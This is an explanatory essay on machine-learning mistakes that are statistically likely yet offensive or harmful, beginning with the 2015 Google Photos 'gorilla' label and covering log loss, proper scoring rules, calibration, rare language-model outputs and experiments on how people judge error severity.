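# Errors that are statistically reasonable yet egregious by human standards

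## The photo-labelling error of 2015 and the basic terms

Machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn a task from examples, sometimes make mistakes that are ordinary given their data but outrageous to the people who see them. The measures that engineers normally use to train and test these systems count such a mistake as one error among many. Correcting this requires finding out what people object to in a mistake and expressing it in a form that a program can use. The best-known mistake of this kind is a label that Google's photo service gave in 2015 to pictures of two Black friends.

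Google released Google Photos in May 2015. The service sorted each user's pictures into folders according to what they showed. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, found a folder of his own pictures labelled "gorillas". Metz (2021) recounts in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that it held more than 80 photographs from a concert, all of a friend who, like Alciné, is Black. The other folders looked right. They included airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. In WBEZ's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), he explained that people had long used the word to describe Black people, and he traced the comparison back to slavery.

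Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, replied within about two hours and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger called the label "100% not OK", and a spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Business Insider reported that two of the photographs still came up under the label the next morning, after a first fix. Google then decided to stop applying the label to any photograph, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). Zunger also promised longer-term work on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on which words need care when labelling photographs of people.

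The stopgap was still in place three years later. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos easily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking the four words.

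The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a smaller test, with 44 images and the apps of four companies. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, and by then no baboons or orangutans either, so the block seems to have widened after WIRED's test. Apple's app performed similarly, finding "gorilla" only as a printed word, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft's found no animals, and Amazon's returned a range of primates for "gorilla". A Google spokesman said the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and had worked with the Photos team, had supported removing the label "at least for a while".

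These tests don't show whether the underlying software improved, because blocking a word hides both correct and incorrect guesses. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, it didn't name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. This suggests the software could recognize the animal and the company was withholding the word.

It is unclear whether Google still blocks the label in 2026, because the 2023 test seems to be the last one published. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini models. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that it often has trouble finding a monkey at the zoo, which could be due to the old block or just poor search. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose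 searches for "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing in either the old or the new search mode, while "hemp" worked. So Google Photos apparently still suppresses results for some words, but neither report covers a search for gorillas.

### From a photograph to a label

Alciné wrote in a tweet quoted by USA Today, "I understand HOW this happens; the problem is moreso on the WHY." Explaining how it happens takes only a few terms.

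A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one or more categories from a fixed list. The name of a category is its label. People write the list, and the program can only give answers that are on it. Google's 2015 repair removed one label from the answers that users could see, which has the same effect as putting a prohibitive penalty on that answer.

Inside a computer a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each dot, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Google Photos used a neural network, a type of classifier that multiplies and adds these numbers through many successive layers. The multipliers, which engineers call weights, determine what comes out at the end: one score for each label. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the standard recipe, in which the probability of label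 j, out of q labels with scores s₁ to s_q, is

p_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_q)).

Suppose a network has only three labels and scores a photograph 2 for "person", 1 for "gorilla" and 0 for "car". The formula gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. They always add up to 100%, so one label's probability can rise only if another's falls.

A second rule determines what the user sees. The program may show the most probable label, or every label whose probability passes some threshold, and its makers can change the threshold without changing the network. Google changed its threshold after a later incident, which Kayser-Bril describes in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that Google's labelling service tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun". When the testers laid a light overlay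 on the same hand, the tag became "tool". Google apologised, and its service now shows "gun" only when the software's certainty is high.

To train the network, engineers collect a large set of photographs that people have already labelled correctly. They also choose a loss, a formula that scores how badly the network's probabilities fit the correct label for one photograph. The predictive loss is the average of these scores over the whole set, and training is the search for weights that make it small, usually by gradient descent. The computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the predictive loss, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Most classifiers train on log loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks.

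Because the predictive loss is an average, a group of photographs affects it in proportion to the group's size. If 1% of the pictures in a training set show dark-skinned people, and the network starts out equally bad on all the pictures, halving the loss on that 1% lowers the average by only 0.5%, while halving it on the rest lowers the average by 49.5%. A network can therefore reach a very good average while remaining poor on a small group.

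After training, engineers test the network on photographs kept out of the training set and report its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. Accuracy is based on the zero-one loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two classifiers that each mislabel ten photographs out of a thousand both have an accuracy of 99%, even if one only confuses breeds of terrier and the other labels ten people as gorillas.

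Even when every mistake can be measured in money, the more accurate system can be the worse one. *First connection with machine learning*, a teaching text, describes a simulation of 100,000 decisions about factory components. An ordinary classifier chose correctly 87.4% of the time but lost about 26,000 kroner overall. A method that weighed the possible gains and losses was right only 72.7% of the time but made about 10,000 kroner.

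Even highly accurate software can make many gross errors at the scale of Google Photos, which had 500 million users when WIRED ran its test. If each user uploaded one portrait, and the software got one portrait in a million grossly wrong, 500 people would receive such a label. The mistakes are also unevenly distributed. Alciné tweeted that the label appeared only on his photographs with this one friend. An accuracy count would record more than 80 errors there, but pictures of the same person on the same day yield similar numbers and hence similar outputs, so the 80 errors are closer to one weakness repeated many times. The repetition made it worse for Alciné, who might have let a single wrong tag pass, Metz writes.

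### Two scales for a mistake

A mistake is statistically reasonable to the extent that the available data made it likely, or that a good predictor would also have made it. It is egregious to the extent that people judge it far worse than an ordinary mistake. Neither property determines the other, so a mistake can be both statistically reasonable and egregious.

| Mistake | Statistically reasonable? | Egregious? |
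|---|---|---|
| Giving a terrier the wrong breed | Yes; many breeds look nearly alike | Hardly at all |
| Labelling a person a gorilla | Perhaps, after training on few people who look like that person | Extremely |
| Labelling a person a seal | Perhaps, in an odd pose or poor light | Somewhat; it may be comic or hurtful |
| Reading a pedestrian as road | Often, at night or at a distance | Extremely, since the person may die |

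The terrier mistake is clearly reasonable, because people make mistakes like it more readily than good software does. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, more than 120 of them kinds of dog. Confusions between such close categories made up 37% of the human errors analysed, but only 7% of the errors by GoogLeNet, a network from Google. Google's engineers had already counted such errors in a system's favour. Google Research's *Improving Photo Search* says the errors of one photo-search system "often seemed quite reasonable to people", because it confused things that look similar.

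Defending the gorilla label on the grounds of visual similarity makes matters worse, because the slur is the claim of similarity itself. Where the error falls on the first scale depends on which data one has in mind. A training set with few dark-skinned people may have made the mistake likely, but a good predictor trained on a fuller set would not have made it. Some later evidence suggests that skin tone alone can change the labels such systems give. Kayser-Bril reports that AlgorithmWatch put a dark overlay on the skin of cartoon characters, and that in most cases this was enough for Google's labelling service to call a human character an animal. Visually plausible labels can also appal people on subjects other than race. WBEZ notes that the photo site Flickr had tagged pictures of concentration camps as "jungle gyms".

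Biologically, "seal" is the larger error, because gorillas are much more closely related to humans. Most people would still find it less offensive, because there is no history of degrading a race by calling its members seals. But a label without that history can still hurt. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer describes searching an iPhone for pictures of a dog and getting a black-and-white portrait of the photographer's grandmother, eyes closed, in a white headscarf. The photographer suspects that the software was misled by choices meant to honour her humanity, such as the attention to the wrinkles of her face and hand. How much such a label hurts seems to depend on the picture and the viewer as well as the word.

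A driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for road insults no one, but people would still call the error egregious because the car may hit the pedestrian. The system has to classify each part of a camera image, and most of the image ahead of a car is road. If 999 in 1,000 dim grey patches of a certain kind turn out to be road, "road" is the best guess for the next one, even though that guess will be wrong once in a thousand times.

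The remaining combination is a mistake that has no support in the data and offends nobody. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, give the example of a classifier that labels a dog an airplane, which baffles people and somewhat reduces their trust in the system. They use "reasonable" differently from the way it is used above, to describe a mistake in which the wrong label is close in meaning to the right one. Their definition concerns what people expect, so it belongs with the second scale, and a mistake can meet it without any support in the data.

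The 2015 error has three proposed explanations. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people. Olmo and colleagues trace egregious mistakes in general, including the labelling of people as primates, to training losses, which they say penalise all wrong labels equally. Babak Hodjat, chief scientist at Sentient Technologies, said in remarks relayed by Business Insider that such systems lack the context to recognise which differences matter to people culturally. All three explanations can be true, but Kayser-Bril cautions that outsiders cannot identify the causes of such errors at Google or Apple without an independent audit.

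## What predictive loss measures and what it leaves out

People who call a bad mistake "statistically reasonable" may mean that the answer was the most probable one given the input, that the model's probability for it was calibrated, or that the input resembled training examples with that label. A mistake can meet one of these criteria without meeting all of them.

### Three meanings of "statistically reasonable"

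Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the usual illustration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*: if an image classifier is 80% confident on a set of inputs, it should be right on 80% of them. Suppose a program displays every label that scores above 20%. It would display both "person" and "gorilla" for the earlier photograph, which a network scored at 67% "person", 24% "gorilla" and 9% "car". If 24% of the pictures with that "gorilla" score are of gorillas, the score is calibrated, but "gorilla" is still a poor answer because "person" was almost three times as probable.

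Conversely, a network can pick the best answer but give it the wrong probability. In the driving example, 999 in 1,000 dim grey patches were road, so "road" is the best answer. But if the network gives it a probability of 0.9999999, that implies one mistake in ten million patches, when there would be about ten thousand.

A calibrated model can also be nearly useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses constant predictions like this to show that calibration and accuracy are separate properties.

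Resemblance is the weakest of the three defences, because it depends on which examples the engineers collected. If a training set contained hundreds of pictures of gorillas and hardly any of dark-skinned people in poor light, a concert picture of Alciné's friend might have been closer to the pictures of gorillas than to any of the pictures of people. But phone owners photograph their friends at concerts far more often than they photograph gorillas, so "person" was still much more probable. An answer can also be the most probable one when the picture resembles nothing in the training set. A car buried in snow looks like a white mound, but "car" is still the best guess if the mound is in a parking space.

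### Zero-one loss and log loss

For a single photograph, let y be the true label, p_y the probability that the model gave to it, and ŷ the label that the model ranked highest. Then

zero-one loss = 0 if ŷ = y, and 1 if ŷ ≠ y

log loss = −ln p_y

where ln is the natural logarithm. Log loss is 0 if the truth got a probability of 1. It is 0.511 at a probability of 0.6, 2.30 at 0.1 and 6.91 at 0.001, and it is infinite if the model gave the truth no probability at all.

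Neither formula accounts for what the wrong labels mean. In *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, Turney describes a table of costs with a row for each answer and a column for each truth. If right answers cost zero and all wrong answers cost one, the average cost is the ordinary error rate. Turney also noted that most of the machine-learning literature ignored cost, unless accuracy counts as one. Tests marked by error rate also reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank.

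Log loss uses more information than zero-one loss, but only one number per photograph, the probability the model gave the right label. Suppose three models each classify a photograph of a person. The table includes a third measure, the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each label and the truth, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others.

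| Person | Statue | Gorilla | Zero-one loss | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.312 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.312 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.240 |

A model that puts 0.60 on the correct label and 0.39 on "gorilla" has the same log loss as one that puts 0.60 on the correct label and 0.39 on "statue", because log loss depends only on the probability assigned to the correct label. Statisticians call this property locality.

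Locality is hard to give up because of its connection to another property, propriety. A scoring rule is a formula for grading stated probabilities against what happened. It is proper if stating the true probabilities gives a forecaster the best possible average score, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) states that log loss is "essentially the only" proper rule that is strictly local when there are three or more possible outcomes, and credits the result to *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979).

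The word "essentially" allows for only two changes to log loss. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that it can be multiplied by a constant and that a term can be added that depends on which outcome occurred. The added term is the same whatever the model answered, so it can't make "gorilla" a worse mistake than "statue". The result does not apply when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

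Using a non-local score doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Brier score is strictly proper and non-local, and it ranks the third model in the table best because that model spreads its wrong probability evenly. But the first two models still receive equal scores, because the Brier score depends on how the wrong probability is distributed and not on what the labels mean.

There is also a good argument for keeping a local score. A non-local one can favour a forecaster who gave the truth less probability. If a fourth model put 0.58 on "person" and 0.21 on each of the other labels, its Brier score would be 0.265, better than the first model's 0.312, even though it gave "person" less probability. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a starker case for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. One popular score gives a forecast its best value when the outcome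 falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that outcome no probability at all. Du therefore recommends always including the logarithmic score. The advice is sound for comparing forecasts, but it doesn't address how severe an error is.

Log loss limits severe mistakes indirectly. A model that assigns 0.99 probability to the correct label has only 0.01 left for all the others, including the worst one. If a model had a low log loss on every photograph, there would be little to worry about. But engineers train models to minimize the average loss, which can be low even when the loss on a few photographs is high.

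### What the average hides

Suppose a model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.001 on one photograph in a million. The log loss on that photograph is 6.9, which adds about 0.000007 to the mean. If the model assigned the correct label 0.6 on all the other photographs, raising that probability to 0.600004 would offset the increase. Even a probability of one in a billion for the correct label would add only 0.00002, because logarithms grow slowly. The same photograph adds one millionth to the mean under zero-one loss.

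In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) say that training large language models to reduce expected loss leaves them prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

Testing on fresh examples doesn't help much if there are too few of them. A test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million case. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that n random samples are enough to estimate a probability larger than about 1/n. If the probability is much smaller, the sample will almost always contain no such cases, whether the true figure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

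### The case for ignoring severity

A statistician could reply that predictive loss is meant to get the probabilities right, not to measure severity, and that people can weigh the consequences afterwards.

The reply rests on strict propriety. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who states 70% has an expected log loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.611. Stating 90% raises this to 0.765, and stating 50% raises it to 0.693. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected log loss is

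−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the stated probability p is zero only when p equals the true probability q, so q is the only best forecast. Not every natural-looking score has this property. If the forecaster earned p points when the event happened and 1 − p when it didn't, the best policy would be to state 100% for anything more likely than not. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, since when the true probability is 70%, every forecast above one half has the same expected loss.

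Suppose a model has learned the true probability of every label for every input. A photo company can weigh these probabilities by how harmful it considers each error and choose the answer with the lowest expected harm. It may decide never to risk the label "gorilla" on a picture that could be of a person. A wildlife researcher with a camera in the forest can use the same model, but may prefer to see every possible gorilla and discard the mistakes. No method that works from the same photographs can achieve a lower expected harm for either user, so training the model on one user's priorities would not help that user and might make the model worse for the other.

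Real models never reach this ideal, but Błasiok and colleagues show that a model can be calibrated without being the best possible one. If events to which a model assigns a 70% probability happen only 60% of the time, replacing every 70% with 60% would reduce its log loss. When no such simple adjustment would reduce the loss, the model must already be close to calibrated. They argue heuristically that long training of a large network should already have made any improvements of this kind.

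Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to language models and tested it on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They put each question to a model several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share with how often that answer was right. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to be calibrated in this way, were well calibrated on four sets of questions as long as they answered without reasoning at length first.

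But the reply depends on the model giving the true probability for each input, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model assigns a 10% risk of a disease to equal numbers of women and men, and 5% of the women and 15% of the men turn out to have it. The model is calibrated over all the patients but wrong about both groups. A doctor who relied on it would overtreat the women and undertreat the men.

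### Limited capacity and limited data

In practice, engineers search for the lowest loss among the models that a certain design can express, which may not include one that gives the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two classes of equal size, where each input is a single number. Inputs from the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from the second between −1 and 3. The true probability that an input belongs to the second class is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression, a standard method, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss climbs steadily through the overlap and passes 75% while the true probability is still 50%. More data would not help, because the method can't express the flat stretch.

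This error can lead to harmful decisions. Suppose a false alarm does 2 units of harm and a missed event does 1, so a user should raise the alarm only if the probability of the event is above 67%. Where the curve gives 75%, the user would raise the alarm. The true probability there is 50%, so the expected harm is 1 unit, compared with 0.5 for keeping quiet. The curve has to be wrong somewhere, and training on log loss put the error where it leads this user to the worse choice.

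*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods for making decisions from data. One fits the probabilities by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising log loss, and then picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. The other fits the model by directly minimising the cost of the decisions it leads to. Large avoidable losses are rarer with the direct method when the model is clearly wrong about the world, and rarer with the two-step method when the model is nearly right. So the statistician's reply still holds when the model is only approximately right, but not when it is clearly wrong.

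These theorems concern problems such as ordering stock and choosing investments, so they don't show which case a photo classifier falls under. An earlier paper on the same comparison, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023), cautions that a correct model may have too many parameters to estimate accurately from a small sample, and a smaller, wrong model may then do better.

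Scarce data also make it hard to decide when to risk a severe mistake, because the more severe the mistake, the smaller the probabilities the decision depends on and the harder they are to estimate. Suppose a company thinks that calling a person a gorilla is a million times worse than leaving a gorilla unlabelled. It should then apply the label only if the chance that the picture shows a person is below about one in a million. With 10,000 comparable photographs, it can't tell whether that chance is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

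### The costs inside a proper score

Even strictly proper scores can rank imperfect models differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of solar flares. By the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were slightly better than those from Trinity College Dublin. By log loss, the Korean forecasts were infinitely worse, because they had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

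Mark Schervish explained such differences in 1989. His result concerns forecasts with two possible outcomes, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead of a car. Suppose the model gives this a probability p, and the car brakes if p is at least some threshold c. Let the penalty be c for a needless stop and 1 − c for failing to brake for a pedestrian. Braking then minimizes the expected penalty exactly when p is at least c. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, then c is 0.001, and the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is at least one in a thousand.

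Each value of c thus represents one view of how the two mistakes compare. Schervish showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a mixture of the costs at all these thresholds:

score(p) = ∫₀¹ (cost at threshold c) × w(c) dc.

The weight w(c) is how much the score counts the view that c represents. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this assumes people set the threshold optimally for their costs.

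According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), log loss has the weight w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). If there is a pedestrian and the predicted probability of one was p, the car fails to brake at every threshold c above p, with a penalty of 1 − c each time. Multiplying the penalty by the weight gives 1/c, and integrating that from p to 1 gives −ln p, the log loss. A constant weight gives the Brier score in the same way. Zero-one loss puts all its weight on c = ½, which treats failing to brake and braking needlessly as equally bad.

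Log loss therefore makes assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 1,001 at a threshold of 0.001. This is equivalent to giving equal weight to every tenfold range in the ratio of the two errors' severity, so the views that a collision is 10 to 100 times worse than a needless stop count as much, in total, as the views that it is 100 to 1,000 times worse. The weighting is also symmetrical, so the view that a needless stop is 999 times worse than a collision, which hardly anyone holds, counts as much as the opposite view.

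The economist Reinhard Selten, in a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the large weights that the logarithmic rule places at the extremes. He argued that the rule makes small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal and makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call something impossible that then happens, a value judgment he found unacceptable. Such a heavy penalty seems right when a model rules out a pedestrian who is there and excessive when it rules out the correct breed of terrier, which is a reason to choose the weights according to the task.

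A score can weight some thresholds more than others and remain strictly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies such a score to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The agent states its probability of eventual success. Because overconfidence about a task that then fails can delay a handover to a human, the score can penalise it more by putting more weight on lower thresholds.

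For a yes-or-no question, a single ratio can describe how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. A program that chooses among a thousand labels can make 999,000 different errors, one for each pairing of a true label with a wrong one. Each error can have its own degree of seriousness, and a curve over a single threshold cannot represent all of these differences.

### From probabilities to an answer

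Even a model with perfect probabilities can make egregious mistakes if the program picks the most probable label. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) show in *What Should AI See?* that this common rule amounts to treating every confusion as equally bad, an attitude they call "robotistic". In their example, a network assigns part of a street scene a 60% probability of being "street" and a 40% probability of being "dog". The usual rule selects "street", but "dog" is the better answer if mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the opposite mistake.

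The statistician's reply covers this case if somebody carries out the second step. Chan and colleagues found no explicit mention of the problem in the recommendations on automated driving from German, European and international ethics commissions. Software engineers who keep the usual rule have also chosen how much weight to give each kind of error, perhaps without noticing.

### Language models and rare outputs

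Language models turn probabilities into an answer differently. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program usually draws one at random according to these probabilities.

A photo app that displays only the most probable label would show "person" with either of the first two models in the table above. If the app instead sampled its label from the model's probabilities, the first model would produce "gorilla" for 1% of such pictures and the second for 39%, even though the two models have the same log loss.

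The formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every output is possible unless the program blocks unlikely tokens. An output with a probability of one in a million will appear about 1,000 times in a billion responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test with 1,000 responses would have about a 0.1% chance of producing that output.

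A model's outputs can be unacceptable even if it predicts perfectly. If one reply in a million in the training text contained a racial slur, a model that had learned the true probabilities would produce slurs at the same rate. A forecaster's probability for a storm doesn't affect whether the storm happens, but a language model's probability for an insult is the rate at which users will receive it.

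After a base model learns to predict text, chatbot developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies, which can make bad outputs much rarer. But this training moves the model away from the setting where the statistician's reply applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction training by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers, systematically broke the base models' calibration. The probabilities such a chatbot assigns are no longer a reliable guide to how often its answers are right.

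A developer could avoid the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but unusual inputs from some users would still cause rare failures. Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability that a random input makes a chosen token the most probable one in small language models. They focus on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

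Researchers have found better ways to use a limited number of samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts effort towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the failure being measured. In experiments on safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. Such methods estimate how often an already specified failure occurs, so they can't discover which outputs people would find egregious.

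Even the choice among these methods depends on how much each kind of error matters. Parulekar and Liu compared their own method with an older one that tends to overestimate rare probabilities. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better, because its bias provides a safety margin. They suggest that the older method may therefore be the better choice for auditing catastrophic failures.

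## What people judge to be a serious mistake

How bad people judge a mistake to be depends on at least four things. Harm is what the mistake does to someone's health, safety or money. Obviousness is how easily a person can see that the answer is wrong. Strangeness is how hard it is to imagine a competent person making it. Insult is how much it offends the people it concerns. Insult is also a kind of harm, but it is useful to separate the two because insult depends on what words and comparisons mean to people.

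A mistake can be harmful, obvious, unlike human error or insulting while having little of the other three qualities. If a medical chatbot approves two drugs that together cause internal bleeding, the patient may die, but has no way of noticing the mistake, and busy doctors miss drug interactions too. A chatbot that finds two r's in "strawberry" is obviously wrong, but harms nobody. If a list of 200 French rivers includes a brand of toothpaste, most readers will never reach it, but no person compiling the list would have made that mistake. An automated letter that addresses a female surgeon as "Nurse" may insult her, although people often make the same mistake and a stranger would see nothing wrong with the letter.

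The "gorilla" label of 2015 was obvious, strange and insulting all at once, which may be why it became so notorious.

Obvious mistakes can do less harm because people can notice and correct them. Few people who read that they should put glue on a pizza will do it. But blind people who use software to describe photographs can't check the descriptions (van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*), so even glaring mistakes are hidden from them.

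### Easy, difficult and impossible items

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested whether people judge a classifier more harshly when its mistakes are easy to spot. They used sentences from shoppers describing a laptop or jacket they wanted to buy. First, 54 people tried to identify the product from single sentences. Everyone recognised a jacket from "lots of pockets and a hood", and about three-quarters recognised one from a sentence about being easy to clean and store. When a shopper just wanted "a new cheap one", people could only guess.

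Another 225 people then judged the output of five made-up classifiers, 45 people to each. Each person saw 30 labelled sentences one at a time and said whether they agreed with the label. Afterwards they estimated how many labels had been right and rated the classifier's performance from 1 to 7. Three of the classifiers labelled the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind, and were all 73% accurate, differing only in which eight sentences they got wrong.

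| Where the eight mistakes fell | Actual accuracy | Labels that participants agreed with | Accuracy that participants estimated | Rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% | 5.49 |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% | 5.87 |

The three estimates of accuracy differed significantly from one another. On the seven-point rating, only the classifier with mistakes on impossible sentences stood out.

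The main reason seems to be that participants missed many of the less obvious mistakes. When eight of the ten impossible sentences had the wrong label, participants still accepted 67% of their labels. Some said they accepted the label whenever they were in doubt. When the mistakes were on easy sentences, participants accepted only 21% of the labels on those sentences, almost exactly the share that were correct.

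Participants showed little sign of exaggerating the obvious mistakes. Their estimate of 66% was close to the 64% of labels they had agreed with. It fell below the true figure because they also rejected some correct labels on the harder sentences. So the experiment gives good evidence that obviousness affects how many mistakes people see, but not that it makes each mistake seem worse.

People can also see mistakes where there are none. Two of the five classifiers made no mistakes, but participants thought the one that labelled the mixed sentences was significantly less accurate than the one that labelled only easy sentences.

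### How strange mistakes affect trust

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what people infer about a system from a mistake it makes. They hypothesized that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, which they call human projection. This is a good rule for judging other people, since someone who can't do an easy sum probably can't do a hard one.

How hard people found a problem was a bad guide to whether ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot model, would solve it. In a test of 414 school mathematics problems, people got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

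Other participants then predicted whether problems would be solved, 222 of them by a randomly chosen person and 911 by ChatGPT. Confidence in ChatGPT fell as the problems got harder for humans, although it should not have fallen at all. The drop was about half as steep as the drop in confidence in a person. Participants then saw one result on a different problem and could revise their prediction. Their expectations fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

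This way of thinking can make people trust AI too much as well as too little. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% ended up giving it every problem, and 73% found the best policy.

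Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one of a stock of answers that people have checked. Sometimes it picks a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or which brand of baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but the baby food answer is a stranger misunderstanding.

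The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, users asked the same question in different words and got answers that parents rated equally useless. But the parents gave very different estimates of the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in that way.

They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Of these parents, 451 saw useless answers that were more reasonable, and 454 saw ones that were less reasonable. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more in the second group, and expectations of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more. When the parents could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of articles, 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the others.

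Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is much stronger evidence than the later use.

None of these parents had asked the questions themselves, so the difference can't be due to harm. It could partly be that some errors are easier to notice. A parent skimming an answer to a question about installing a car seat might not notice that it doesn't name a brand, but would almost certainly notice if it were about baby food.

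### Wrong colours, genders, ages and clothes

Mistakes that change the same amount of text can also differ in severity. Van Miltenburg and colleagues took seven photographs of people and wrote four Chinese descriptions of each, every one with a single wrong character. The wrong character changed the person's gender or age, or the type or colour of their clothing. A man playing tennis in a yellow shirt became a woman, a boy, a man in a yellow coat or a man in a purple shirt. Measures that only compare the wording of two descriptions would score all four mistakes the same.

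In the experiment, 61 volunteers rated the quality of each faulty description from 0 to 100 while seeing it next to the photograph and the correct description. Descriptions with age mistakes averaged 50.6, those with clothing-type mistakes 45.9, those with gender mistakes 41.0 and those with colour mistakes 36.5.

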